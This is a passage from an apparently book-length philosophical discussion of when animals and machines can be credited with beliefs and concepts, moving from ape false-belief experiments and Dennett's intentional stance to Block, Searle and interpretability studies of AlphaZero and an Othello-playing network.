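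The philosopher Kristin Andrews objects that the chimpanzee might have learned only that nobody can *do* much in blue goggles. Lurz was not fully convinced by these tests either, and had designed his own. In it, a low-ranking chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one who takes real yellow bananas but ignores fake orange ones. She learns that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. If she then goes for a yellow banana that the dominant can see only through the red screen, Lurz thinks she must understand that it looks orange to him. If she were tracking only the direction of his gaze, she would expect him to take the banana.

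Buckner replies that Lurz did not take his own method far enough, because the colour of the screen is also observable. The chimpanzee might group "yellow thing behind a red screen" with "orange thing in the open", and expect the dominant to ignore both, without thinking about how anything looks to the dominant.

Buckner thinks that better experiments alone will never settle whether chimpanzees represent seeing. People recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. If someone put a horse in a cow costume, played recorded moos and added the smell of manure, we would be fooled. By the reasoning of those who doubt that chimpanzees represent seeing, we therefore have no concept of a cow, only of these cues. The doubters have to explain why their argument does not apply to us and cows. In Buckner's view, the dispute is about what makes a representation stand for a thing itself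 rather than the evidence of it, and researchers have not agreed on an answer.

This shows that the recipe's rival is not the better explanation just because someone can always construct it, but it does not show that apes have the concept of seeing, let alone belief. We have good reason to say that people think about cows, because they stop calling something a cow when they find a horse under the costume, whatever it smells like. The ants that carry off a live nestmate daubed with acid do not correct themselves in this way. The goggles test is valuable because it tests whether an ape will similarly set aside the usual evidence of seeing, such as open eyes pointing at the food, when her own experience shows that it is misleading.

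The other way to answer sceptics is to collect many different experiments. A rule about where people last saw things may explain one result, but other results will need other rules. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers counted at least nine rules that sceptics needed to explain the work on chimpanzees, where a single ability to understand others might be enough. The strength of this argument depends on whether the results can be repeated, because those that can't be repeated don't need to be explained by beliefs.

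### Four accounts and what they predict

Psychologists have proposed four main accounts of the positive results. They agree about the simplest tests but differ about where infants and apes should fail:

| Account | What the subject keeps track of | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full concept of belief | What others take to be so, however they came to think it | Only where a task demands too much attention, memory or language |
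| Minimal system (Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill) | Which object someone has encountered, and where | Where it matters how the object appears to that person |
| Behaviour rules (Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman) | Regularities, such as that people search where they last saw a thing | Where no familiar rule covers the case |
| Low-level effects (Heyes) | Colours, movements and its own memory of the scene | Where experimenters control for attention and memory |

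On the last account, an infant might overlook the toy's second move while the actor is away, and so picture the toy in its old place. Krupenye and colleagues found from the eye-tracking data that the apes did watch such moves. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, 18-month-olds looked more at an object's real location than at the empty one, whether the agent's belief was true or false. But nine-month-olds made an error, as the title indicates, and the infants in the 2005 experiment were between these ages. Heyes also recommends controls with inanimate objects. If apes looked at the same haystack when a rolling barrel replaced the man, we would have no reason to explain their looks by the man's beliefs.

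Perner and Ruffman argued in 2005 that the spoken task is convincing only because four-year-olds also understand false beliefs of many other kinds. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) responded by testing whether 18-month-olds understand false beliefs about *which* object something is, and reported that they do. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that when two helpers had not seen the toys move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that used to hold the toy someone wanted. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* likewise measured what apes did to help a person, not where they looked. A rule about where people search does not easily explain why toddlers would like someone for opening the wrong box, but a sceptic could always add another rule.

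The minimal system is the most interesting alternative because it allows infants and apes to understand something about other minds without having the concept of belief. It tracks what Apperly and Butterfill call "registrations". When the man sees King Kong enter the left haystack, the ape records that he has registered King Kong there. If King Kong then leaves without the man seeing, the record doesn't change, and the ape expects the man to go left. She does not need to think of him as mistaken, so she does not need the idea of truth that Davidson thought the concept of belief requires. Simple neural networks have also passed some wordless false-belief tests, which is another reason to doubt that passing requires a concept of belief.

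A registration links a person to an object and a place, but not to a way of seeing the object. Scott and Baillargeon's result with identity therefore favours the full concept. But *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?* (Woo, Chisholm and Spelke, 2024) describes a limit on toddlers' reasoning about how people can see the same object differently, as when one person looking at a light in the sky sees a twinkling light and another sees a planet. The minimal account predicts such a limit.

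For apes, the minimal account currently seems the best supported, because it explains their first looks without crediting them with more than the films tested. Another film could test it further. Suppose King Kong takes off his suit while the man is indoors, and is standing in plain view as an ordinary person when the man returns with his stick. If apes only track registrations, they should expect the man to attack him, because the man can see where he is. If they have the concept of belief, they should expect the man to walk past him to the haystack. But they might also expect this because they have learned that the man attacks only things that look like King Kong. The film could therefore count against the minimal account without proving that apes have the concept of belief.

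## The chess computer and Dennett's intentional stance

Nobody can see what an ape believes, so a sceptic can always seek another explanation for where it looks. Daniel Dennett thought that observers often demand too much evidence. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if someone can reliably predict what it will do by attributing them to it. He often illustrated this with a chess computer.

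### Three ways to predict a move

Suppose Ingrid is playing against such a computer, and her bishop attacks its rook. The only good reply is to move the rook to e8, where it will be safe. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances from which she could predict that the computer will make this move.

The *physical stance* relies on the laws of nature. Ingrid would need to know the state of every circuit and trace the effects of her last move through the machine until it produced "rook to e8". This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. People usually take the physical stance when something is wrong, as when they predict that a computer will not respond because it is unplugged.

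If she had a copy of the program, she could take the *design stance* instead and ignore the circuits. A typical chess program lists the legal moves, looks at the possible replies to each, scores the resulting positions and picks the move that leads to the best score. Ingrid could follow these instructions by hand and, after a great deal of arithmetic, predict rook to e8. She would be right unless the machine malfunctioned. But Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

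That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which she asks what a rational player would do in the computer's place. She reasons that the computer wants to win, so it does not want to lose a rook for nothing, and that it knows where her bishop is. Since moving to e8 is the only good way to save the rook, she predicts that it will move there. This takes her a few seconds, but the prediction can now fail if the program is badly designed, as well as if the machine breaks down.

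The three stances are compatible. Ingrid could take the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while rewriting its program, and the physical stance while repairing its hardware.

### From prediction to belief

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the procedure for the intentional stance:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
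3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

For the second step, Dennett starts by crediting the system with believing every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. The procedure often fails to single out one action. But in most chess positions, perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so even a rough prediction rules out many moves.

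In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. He wrote that people could call what they ascribed to it "belief-analogues" if they preferred, and they would make the same predictions. But ten years later he claimed that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to being one. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues took a similar approach to chatbots in *Large Language Models* (2023).

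The intentional stance threatens to make everything a believer. A lectern behaves like a rational agent that thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new by treating it as an agent. We already knew it would stay put, and we invented the beliefs to fit. But he counts the thermostat as a believer, though of the simplest kind, and says there is no magic moment on the way from thermostats to people.

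In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) had already rejected a similar remark about thermostats by the computer scientist John McCarthy. Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. Dennett would say that Searle is treating an enormous difference of degree as a difference in kind. They agree about everything the thermostat does, so neither can settle the dispute by pointing to it.

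### A belief that nobody wrote down

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from processes that had other purposes.

If the designer was right, we can correctly attribute a belief to a system even if the system never states it and nobody could find it written inside. We already accept this for people. Long before anyone asked her, Ingrid believed that no giraffe had ever captained the ferry, though she had probably never had the thought.

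Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes Dennett's story and agrees that such descriptions can be useful, but he doubts that they all describe beliefs. He imagines several ways in which the queen might come out early:

- The program may have a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece. While running, it then forms the explicit goal of bringing out the queen, even though its programmer never mentioned queens.
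- It may consider the lesser pieces first, and turn to the queen only when their moves are not aggressive enough. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so it turns to the queen too soon.
- Its tactics for controlling the centre may be so poor that good opponents can force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights.

Cummins observes that in the last case, bringing out the queen is really the opponent's goal. He also thinks that a program containing the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" would not thereby believe that it should. It would carry out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The content would count as a belief only if the system represented it, could use it as a premise in reasoning, and could revise it in light of evidence.

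The giraffe is a reason to doubt that the content must always be represented, at least if that means written down somewhere. Cummins's other two requirements are more plausible, and an observer can look for signs of both without opening the machine. She could first play badly, making no threats. If the queen now stayed at home, her opponents had been luring it out, and the designer was wrong to locate the belief in the program. If the queen still came out, she could beat the program 50 times by chasing it and see whether the program changed how it played. A program that never did might have only a habit. The designer's remark would still predict its play very well in either case, so a successful prediction is weaker evidence of belief than Dennett's definition implies.

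### When is a pattern real?

Another complaint about the intentional stance is that the beliefs and desires it attributes are useful fictions. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 sketch of a view he saw emerging among philosophers, that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although in practice we cannot do without talking about them. The computer's desire to save its rook would then be no more real than the lectern's desire to stay put.

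Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, responds by asking what makes any pattern real. He printed six pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. The same program produced all six. It printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, and then added random noise. About 1% of the dots were wrong in the clearest picture and half were wrong in the worst, where nobody could see any bars.

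Now suppose that we want to send someone an exact copy of a picture. We can list all the dots, which takes 900 bits, or we can describe the bars and list the exceptions. Say that it takes 100 bits to describe the bars. Each exception takes another 10 bits, because ten binary digits are enough to give every dot its own number (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The totals are:

- with 9 dots wrong, 100 + (9 × 10) = 190 bits
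- with 90 dots wrong, 100 + (90 × 10) = 1,000 bits
- with 450 dots wrong, 100 + (450 × 10) = 4,600 bits

The description of the bars saves 710 bits in the first case. In the second, a more efficient code for the exceptions would bring the total down to a little over 500 bits, although the description seems at first to save nothing. No code will shorten the description in the third case, where the dots are practically random. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The bars are therefore real in the first two pictures but not in the third.

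This is a good answer to the charge that the computer's desires are fictions. We can describe the dots however we like, but we can't choose how many bits a description will save. If the desires were inventions, Ingrid would have to correct her predictions so often that she might as well have memorised the computer's moves. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but nobody has done so by betting on them.

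However, the criterion does not show that the pattern is one of *belief*. "It gets its queen out early" is shorter than "It thinks it should get its queen out early" and predicts the queen's moves just as well. The rook is a better case for Dennett. In one game the computer saves its rook by moving it, in another by taking the bishop, and in a third by putting a pawn in the way. These moves have little in common except that they save the rook, so it is hard to describe them briefly without mentioning what the computer is trying to do.

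The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett whether people would have no beliefs from the point of view of Martians who could predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. Dennett answers that these Martians would overlook a real pattern if they did not see what different movements have in common. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market will be the same.

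John Conway's Game of Life offers a similar example without Martians. It is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess player in it out of some ten trillion squares. Anyone who knew the rule could predict every square with certainty, given enough time. But someone who realised it was playing chess could predict its next move in her head. She might be wrong, since it might play badly, but she would have found a pattern that the rule alone does not reveal.

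### Rabbits, rooks and Ella

Even if Ingrid is entitled to say that the computer wants to save its rook, she may not know which concept it is using. Rooks are the pieces that can move any distance along a row or column but not diagonally, and in many programs they are also the pieces worth five points. A program that represented rooks only as five-point pieces would make the same moves as one that represented them by how they move.

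The American philosopher W. V. Quine made this kind of problem famous in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might apply to attached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't settle which is meant, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage. The linguist could point first to the ears and then to the feet, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. But he must already have translated "same" to ask this, and under a different translation of that word, "rabbit part" would fit the answers too. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

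Ingrid can rule out some of the alternatives by changing the rules. If rooks could move only one square at a time, a player who valued them for their mobility would stop protecting them, but a program that always scored a rook at five points would still give up knights to keep them. She might also look for evidence inside the program, as researchers have done with AlphaZero.

Dennett's discussion of the thermostat shows why some doubt would remain. Although he calls it a believer, he denies that it has a concept of heat or of a boiler. Someone could connect the same device to a water tank or a train, and it would control the water level or the speed instead. Dennett imagines giving it an eye for shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do and more reason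 to say that its beliefs are about heat. Ingrid's computer is closer to the simple thermostat, because it would play just as well if she connected it to a puzzle in which coloured lamps replaced the pieces and followed the same rules.

People have so many connections with the world that such a switch is practically impossible. Even so, Dennett accepts that some indeterminacy might remain. He imagines two observers who interpret a woman called Ella in different ways. Over the years both predict her actions well, and their predictions usually agree. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and each treats his own failures as noise. One might predict that she will kill herself while the other does not. Dennett thinks that even if she did, this might not prove that the first observer had been right about her beliefs all along.

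Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which are different ways of reporting the same temperature. Dennett finds this too reassuring, because two working thermometers never lead to conflicting forecasts, whereas Ella's observers do make them. He still thinks an interpretation can become hopeless if its defender has to keep inventing strange beliefs to explain what Ella does. He also thinks that such good rival interpretations of a person hardly ever arise in practice. People give their observers a great deal of behavior to interpret, which makes two unrelated interpretations less likely to fit, just as a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. A chess computer gives Ingrid much less to interpret. She can be confident that it wants to save the piece in the corner, but should be less confident that it thinks of that piece as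 a rook.

### Block's machine and Aunt Bertha

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block describes a machine that would pass any conversation test of up to an hour without being intelligent. Its programmers think of everything a person might type first and write a sensible reply to each remark. They do the same for everything the person might type next, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might have said. The machine, which Block says has the intelligence of a toaster, only has to look up the conversation so far and print the next line.

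The table would be enormous. Suppose the person types only 20 remarks in the hour and chooses each from only 10,000 possibilities. (This is far too few, since there are 81 million ways to ask for the sum of two four-digit numbers.) The programmers need 10,000 replies to the first remark and 10,000 × 10,000 to the second. For the twentieth they need 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

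Nobody will ever build Block's lookup machine, but that does not save the theory that being intelligent just means being able to reply sensibly to anything. Under that theory, the machine would be intelligent by definition. A better objection is that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers, so Block's argument would count against every program. He replies that a machine which could learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, even if people had designed it. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant.

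One could also object that a person can keep talking after an hour, while the machine has nothing left to look up. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for a test of any length. They could, but each machine's script would still end. Someone who defends behaviour as the test of intelligence could require a capacity with no such limit. But it seems odd for the machine's intelligence in the first ten minutes to depend on what it could do next week.

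Block's example is a serious problem for Dennett's claim that reliable predictability is all there is to being a believer. One could predict the machine's replies very well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. The pattern would be real, but the machine would only be reproducing what programmers created by imagining Aunt Bertha. To deny that the machine is a believer, Dennett would have to consider where the pattern comes from.

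It is much less of a problem for an observer's warrant. If a computer talks sensibly to Ingrid for an hour about whatever comes into her head, she can be sure that it is not using a complete table, because no such table would fit in the universe. It might more realistically be using a smaller table of answers to common questions, but she can test for that by asking uncommon ones. If she opened the machine and somehow found Block's table inside, she would have to take back her judgment, though it had been reasonable until then.

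### Searle in the Chinese room

Searle argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. Supporters of the claim pointed to programs such as Roger Schank's, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Schank's program could answer no, although this is not in the story.

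Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

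The obvious reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. But this assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing going on inside him does. When he is asked in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, he has no idea, but when he is asked in Chinese, he gives the right answer, for what look like good reasons. There might be two sets of beliefs in his head, only one of which he can report in English.

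Searle finds this absurd. If it were true, he says, we would also have to admit that his stomach understands things, since we could describe it as processing information. Dennett's treatment of the lectern suggests an answer. Crediting a stomach with beliefs about hamburgers does not help us predict what it will do, whereas treating the Chinese answers as answers lets us predict them very well.

Another reply is to put the computer inside a robot that can see and move, so that its symbols have some connection with actual hamburgers. Dennett's improved thermostat acquired beliefs about heat in a similar way. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's legs, but he does not know this and only follows the rules. Again he looks for understanding in the man, while supporters of this reply would expect to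 find it in the robot.

Others asked Searle how he knew that *people* understood Chinese, if not by their behaviour. He replied that the problem was what he was attributing to other people when he said they had mental states, not how he knew that they had them. This is a fair reply, and it means his argument is about what understanding consists in. As for evidence, he grants that it would be rational, and even irresistible, to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person and we knew nothing more about it. He would withdraw the judgment only if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

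Whether he should withdraw it then depends on whether his argument is sound. From Block's table, Ingrid would learn that somebody else had thought of the replies in advance. From a program, she would learn how the computer arrives at its moves, which counts against its understanding only if programs cannot produce understanding. She has known all along that her opponent runs a program. If Searle is right, she should not say literally that it wants to save its rook, though she should still expect rook to e8. If the systems reply is right, she may have been speaking literally from the start. She cannot find out which is right by playing more games, because Searle and his critics would predict the same moves.

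## AlphaZero's chess concepts, found from inside the program

Ingrid can't find out by playing more games whether her computer thinks of the piece in the corner as a rook or only as something worth five points, but she might by looking inside the program. In a traditional chess program, she could look for the line where a programmer set the rook's value. DeepMind's AlphaZero has no such line. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no advice on how to play, and it became stronger than any human by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, and it has no language, so no one can ask it what it learned.

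AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Given a position, the network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each possible move. The search uses these estimates to explore what might happen next. The main body of the network has 20 layers. Each layer computes 16,384 numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. If AlphaZero has anything like a concept of a threat or a safe king, these numbers should contain some trace of it.

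### Reading concepts off a network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such traces with probes, which are simple formulas for predicting some fact about a position from the activations alone. They counted as a concept any rule that assigns a number to every position. "Has a pair of bishops", for example, gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Philosophers usually mean much more by a concept than a rule for when it applies. Programmers had written many of the rules by hand for Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers added 116 of their own.

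To look for "can capture the opponent's queen", they did roughly the following:

1. They took up to 100,000 positions from human games and worked out for each whether the player to move could capture the queen.
2. They ran the network on these positions and recorded the activations *z*₁, *z*₂, … at one layer.
3. They found weights for which the sum *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … best predicted the right answers, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero.
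4. They tested the resulting probe on new positions.

They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training. A longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), explains that they kept the probes simple because a powerful probe might compute the answer itself. They also tried probes on the raw position and on the untrained network, so they would not credit AlphaZero with something obvious from the board.

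For many concepts, the probes did poorly for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved rapidly. After 64,000 steps, a probe at the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an *r*² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The researchers tested the network without its search, so the network itself must look at least one move ahead.

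The probes' worst mistakes were informative, as the novices' were in the chick-sexing experiment. The probe for Stockfish's score rated 12 positions far too favourably for White, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be taken, because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the threat to the queen. The probe apparently picked up AlphaZero's own assessment where that differed from Stockfish's.

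Some concepts never became readable, including the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. Others, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, were easier to read in early layers than in late ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar drop in another network of grandmaster strength, from up to 85% accuracy to between 50 and 65%. They concluded that its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". A drop could also occur because a network uses information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a simple probe can't read, so a low score is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

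### Teaching grandmasters a concept without a name

A probe of this kind can only find concepts that the researchers already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these probably involved something it had learned late.

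In each position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* that gave the activations in the preferred line at least as high a total as those in the rejected line, at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

They chose the list with the smallest weights overall among those that met this condition, to leave out whatever was irrelevant. Nobody had to say what *v* measured. It might be something AlphaZero was trying to bring about, and they reversed the inequality to find things it was trying to avoid.

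Most of the results were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one in the relevant positions. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared how well they could reconstruct *v* from the activations in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games. If the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was not consistently better, they rejected the concept as probably familiar to people. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

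Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, but nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
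| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did no better on three and got worse on two. With only about four puzzles per concept each time, differences in difficulty could easily have affected the results. The players might also have learned just to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with world champions, who look for strange moves anyway, but no comparison group studied a random selection of AlphaZero's moves. They did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the chosen positions than from random ones. But studying the chosen positions also improved its play in random positions, so some of what it learned was general.

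In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into chasing it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards. The researchers say it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common.

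This may show only that the grandmaster formed a concept, not that AlphaZero had it, since people can learn from things that have no concepts. Climate scientists, for example, learn about past droughts from tree rings, though trees have no concept of drought. AlphaZero is a better candidate than a tree, because *v* came from its own preferences between lines of play and another program could also learn from the examples. So there was probably some pattern in its choices to learn. But the researchers used *v* to group these positions. AlphaZero might have chosen each move for a different reason, and the grandmaster might have found an idea that covered them all.

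A more direct test would be to change the activations in the direction of *v* and see whether AlphaZero's moves change in the way one would expect from the concept. Schut and colleagues did this with concepts that people already had in their preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Nudging the network towards a concept improved its play in puzzles that required it. If nudging it towards an unnamed concept improved its play only in the puzzles that required that concept, that would be much better evidence that the concept was AlphaZero's.

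### The Othello network's internal board

Decoding is weaker evidence than intervention because a network may contain information that it never uses. Even an untrained network can contain such information. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built a small language model to predict moves in the board game Othello. Before training, when its internal connections were still random, the model chose an illegal move 93% of the time. Yet a probe could read from its activations whether a square was black, white or empty with about 74% accuracy, whereas always guessing "empty" would have been right only about half the time. The same problem affects probes for truth in language models.

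In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The network was trained to continue lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, without being shown the board. After training, it chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This copy made errors only 0.02% of the time in games it had not been trained on, so it could not simply have memorised them.

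A probe could read the squares from the trained network with an error rate as low as 1.7%. It had to be more complicated than the probes McGrath and colleagues used, since simple weighted sums were wrong at least 20% of the time. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that simple probes do work if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. The first researchers had been looking for a slightly different concept from the one that fits the network best.

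They then tested whether the network used this internal board. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on C3, a white one next to it on D3, and nothing on E3, the next square in the line. Black may play on E3 because this traps the disc on D3.

1. The network processes the moves so far and predicts E3 as one of the legal moves.
2. The researchers alter its activations until the probe reports that D3 is black.
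3. The network finishes its calculation from the altered activations.

If the network relies on the internal board, it should stop predicting E3, unless a disc there would also trap discs in another direction. If it relies only on the list of moves, which has not changed, it should still predict E3.

Across 1,000 such edits, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Another 1,000 edits produced positions that no legal game could have reached, so the network had certainly never encountered them. Its predictions were still wrong by only 0.06 moves on average, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is good evidence that the network calculates its moves from something like a board.

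When the researchers edited only one layer, later layers sometimes changed the square back. This seems to meet Colin Allen's criterion of detecting one's own errors, but the later layers still had unedited information about earlier moves, so they may just have recalculated the square without detecting an error.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Someone who knows where the discs are can say who is ahead as well as choose a legal move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can put what they have learned to new uses. Their main example was whether a network that predicts planets' orbits has learned Newton's laws. Kepler could predict the orbits very well from geometrical patterns, but Newton's laws also explained them and applied to much else.

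A network trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun learned to predict the next position almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999), even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Anyone who took the intentional stance and assumed that the network knew Newton's law of gravitation would have predicted its output extremely well.

The researchers then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and had it predict the force in other cases. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance.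 A model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the task was possible.

The network had to apply the law to new cases, not define it, much as Jones had to do new sums. The result is therefore strong evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law. The network could still have had other concepts, just as Kepler had the concept of a planet and predicted orbits without Newton's law. Nor does the result show that neural networks in general can't learn the law, since other researchers have recovered it from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

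Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network with a perfect internal board should treat those sequences alike. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes such a "world model" as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the structure of what it represents. Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether two games that ended in the same board got the same label. A transformer, the type of network that Li and colleagues used, was no more consistent after learning Othello than an untrained one. When another type of network had to predict the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its predicted board frequently matched those on the real one.

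The two Othello studies are compatible. Li and colleagues found that editing the board changes the predicted moves accordingly. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the same game do not readily use the board for anything else. A person who could tell which moves were legal but had to learn from scratch what makes two boards the same would have an odd grasp of the game.

### Three tiers of understanding

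Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a way to describe such uneven abilities. They take understanding to be a matter of grasping connections and distinguish three tiers:

1. *Conceptual understanding*: the system connects the many different appearances of a thing or property through one internal feature.
2. *State-of-the-world understanding*: it connects these features to represent particular facts, and keeps track of changes.
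3. *Principled understanding*: it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact rule that unifies them.

The tiers were designed for language models, but they can also be applied to these systems. There is a good case that AlphaZero meets the first, because a simple probe can pick out positions in which a queen can be captured, even though those positions look very different from one another. The Othello network is the best example of the second, because it tracks the state of each square as discs change colour, and its predictions depend on that information.

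The third is harder to reach. The orbit network failed to reach it for gravity, although it predicted positions almost perfectly. The Othello network's success with impossible boards suggests a general rule about trapping discs. But Vafa and colleagues cite other researchers who looked inside a network trained on Othello and found "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that happen to give the right moves. These could also work on an impossible board if each dealt with only a few squares.

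This would not trouble Beckmann and Queloz, who expect a system to contain both sophisticated and crude mechanisms and recommend asking which of them performs a given task. Their recommendation is sensible, but it means a system can belong to the second tier when it predicts moves and to no tier when it has to compare boards. The tiers are more useful for describing what a system does in a particular task than for deciding whether it understands Othello.

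### Is an internal structure a concept?

One might object that none of these structures is a concept. Any system that predicts well will contain something that varies with what it predicts, but that doesn't make it a thought about those things. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this objection using a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active when a text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or when the model received a picture of it, and its strongest activations were all responses to the bridge. Even so, the feature might only have varied with the presence of the bridge, as tree rings vary with drought, without being about the bridge.

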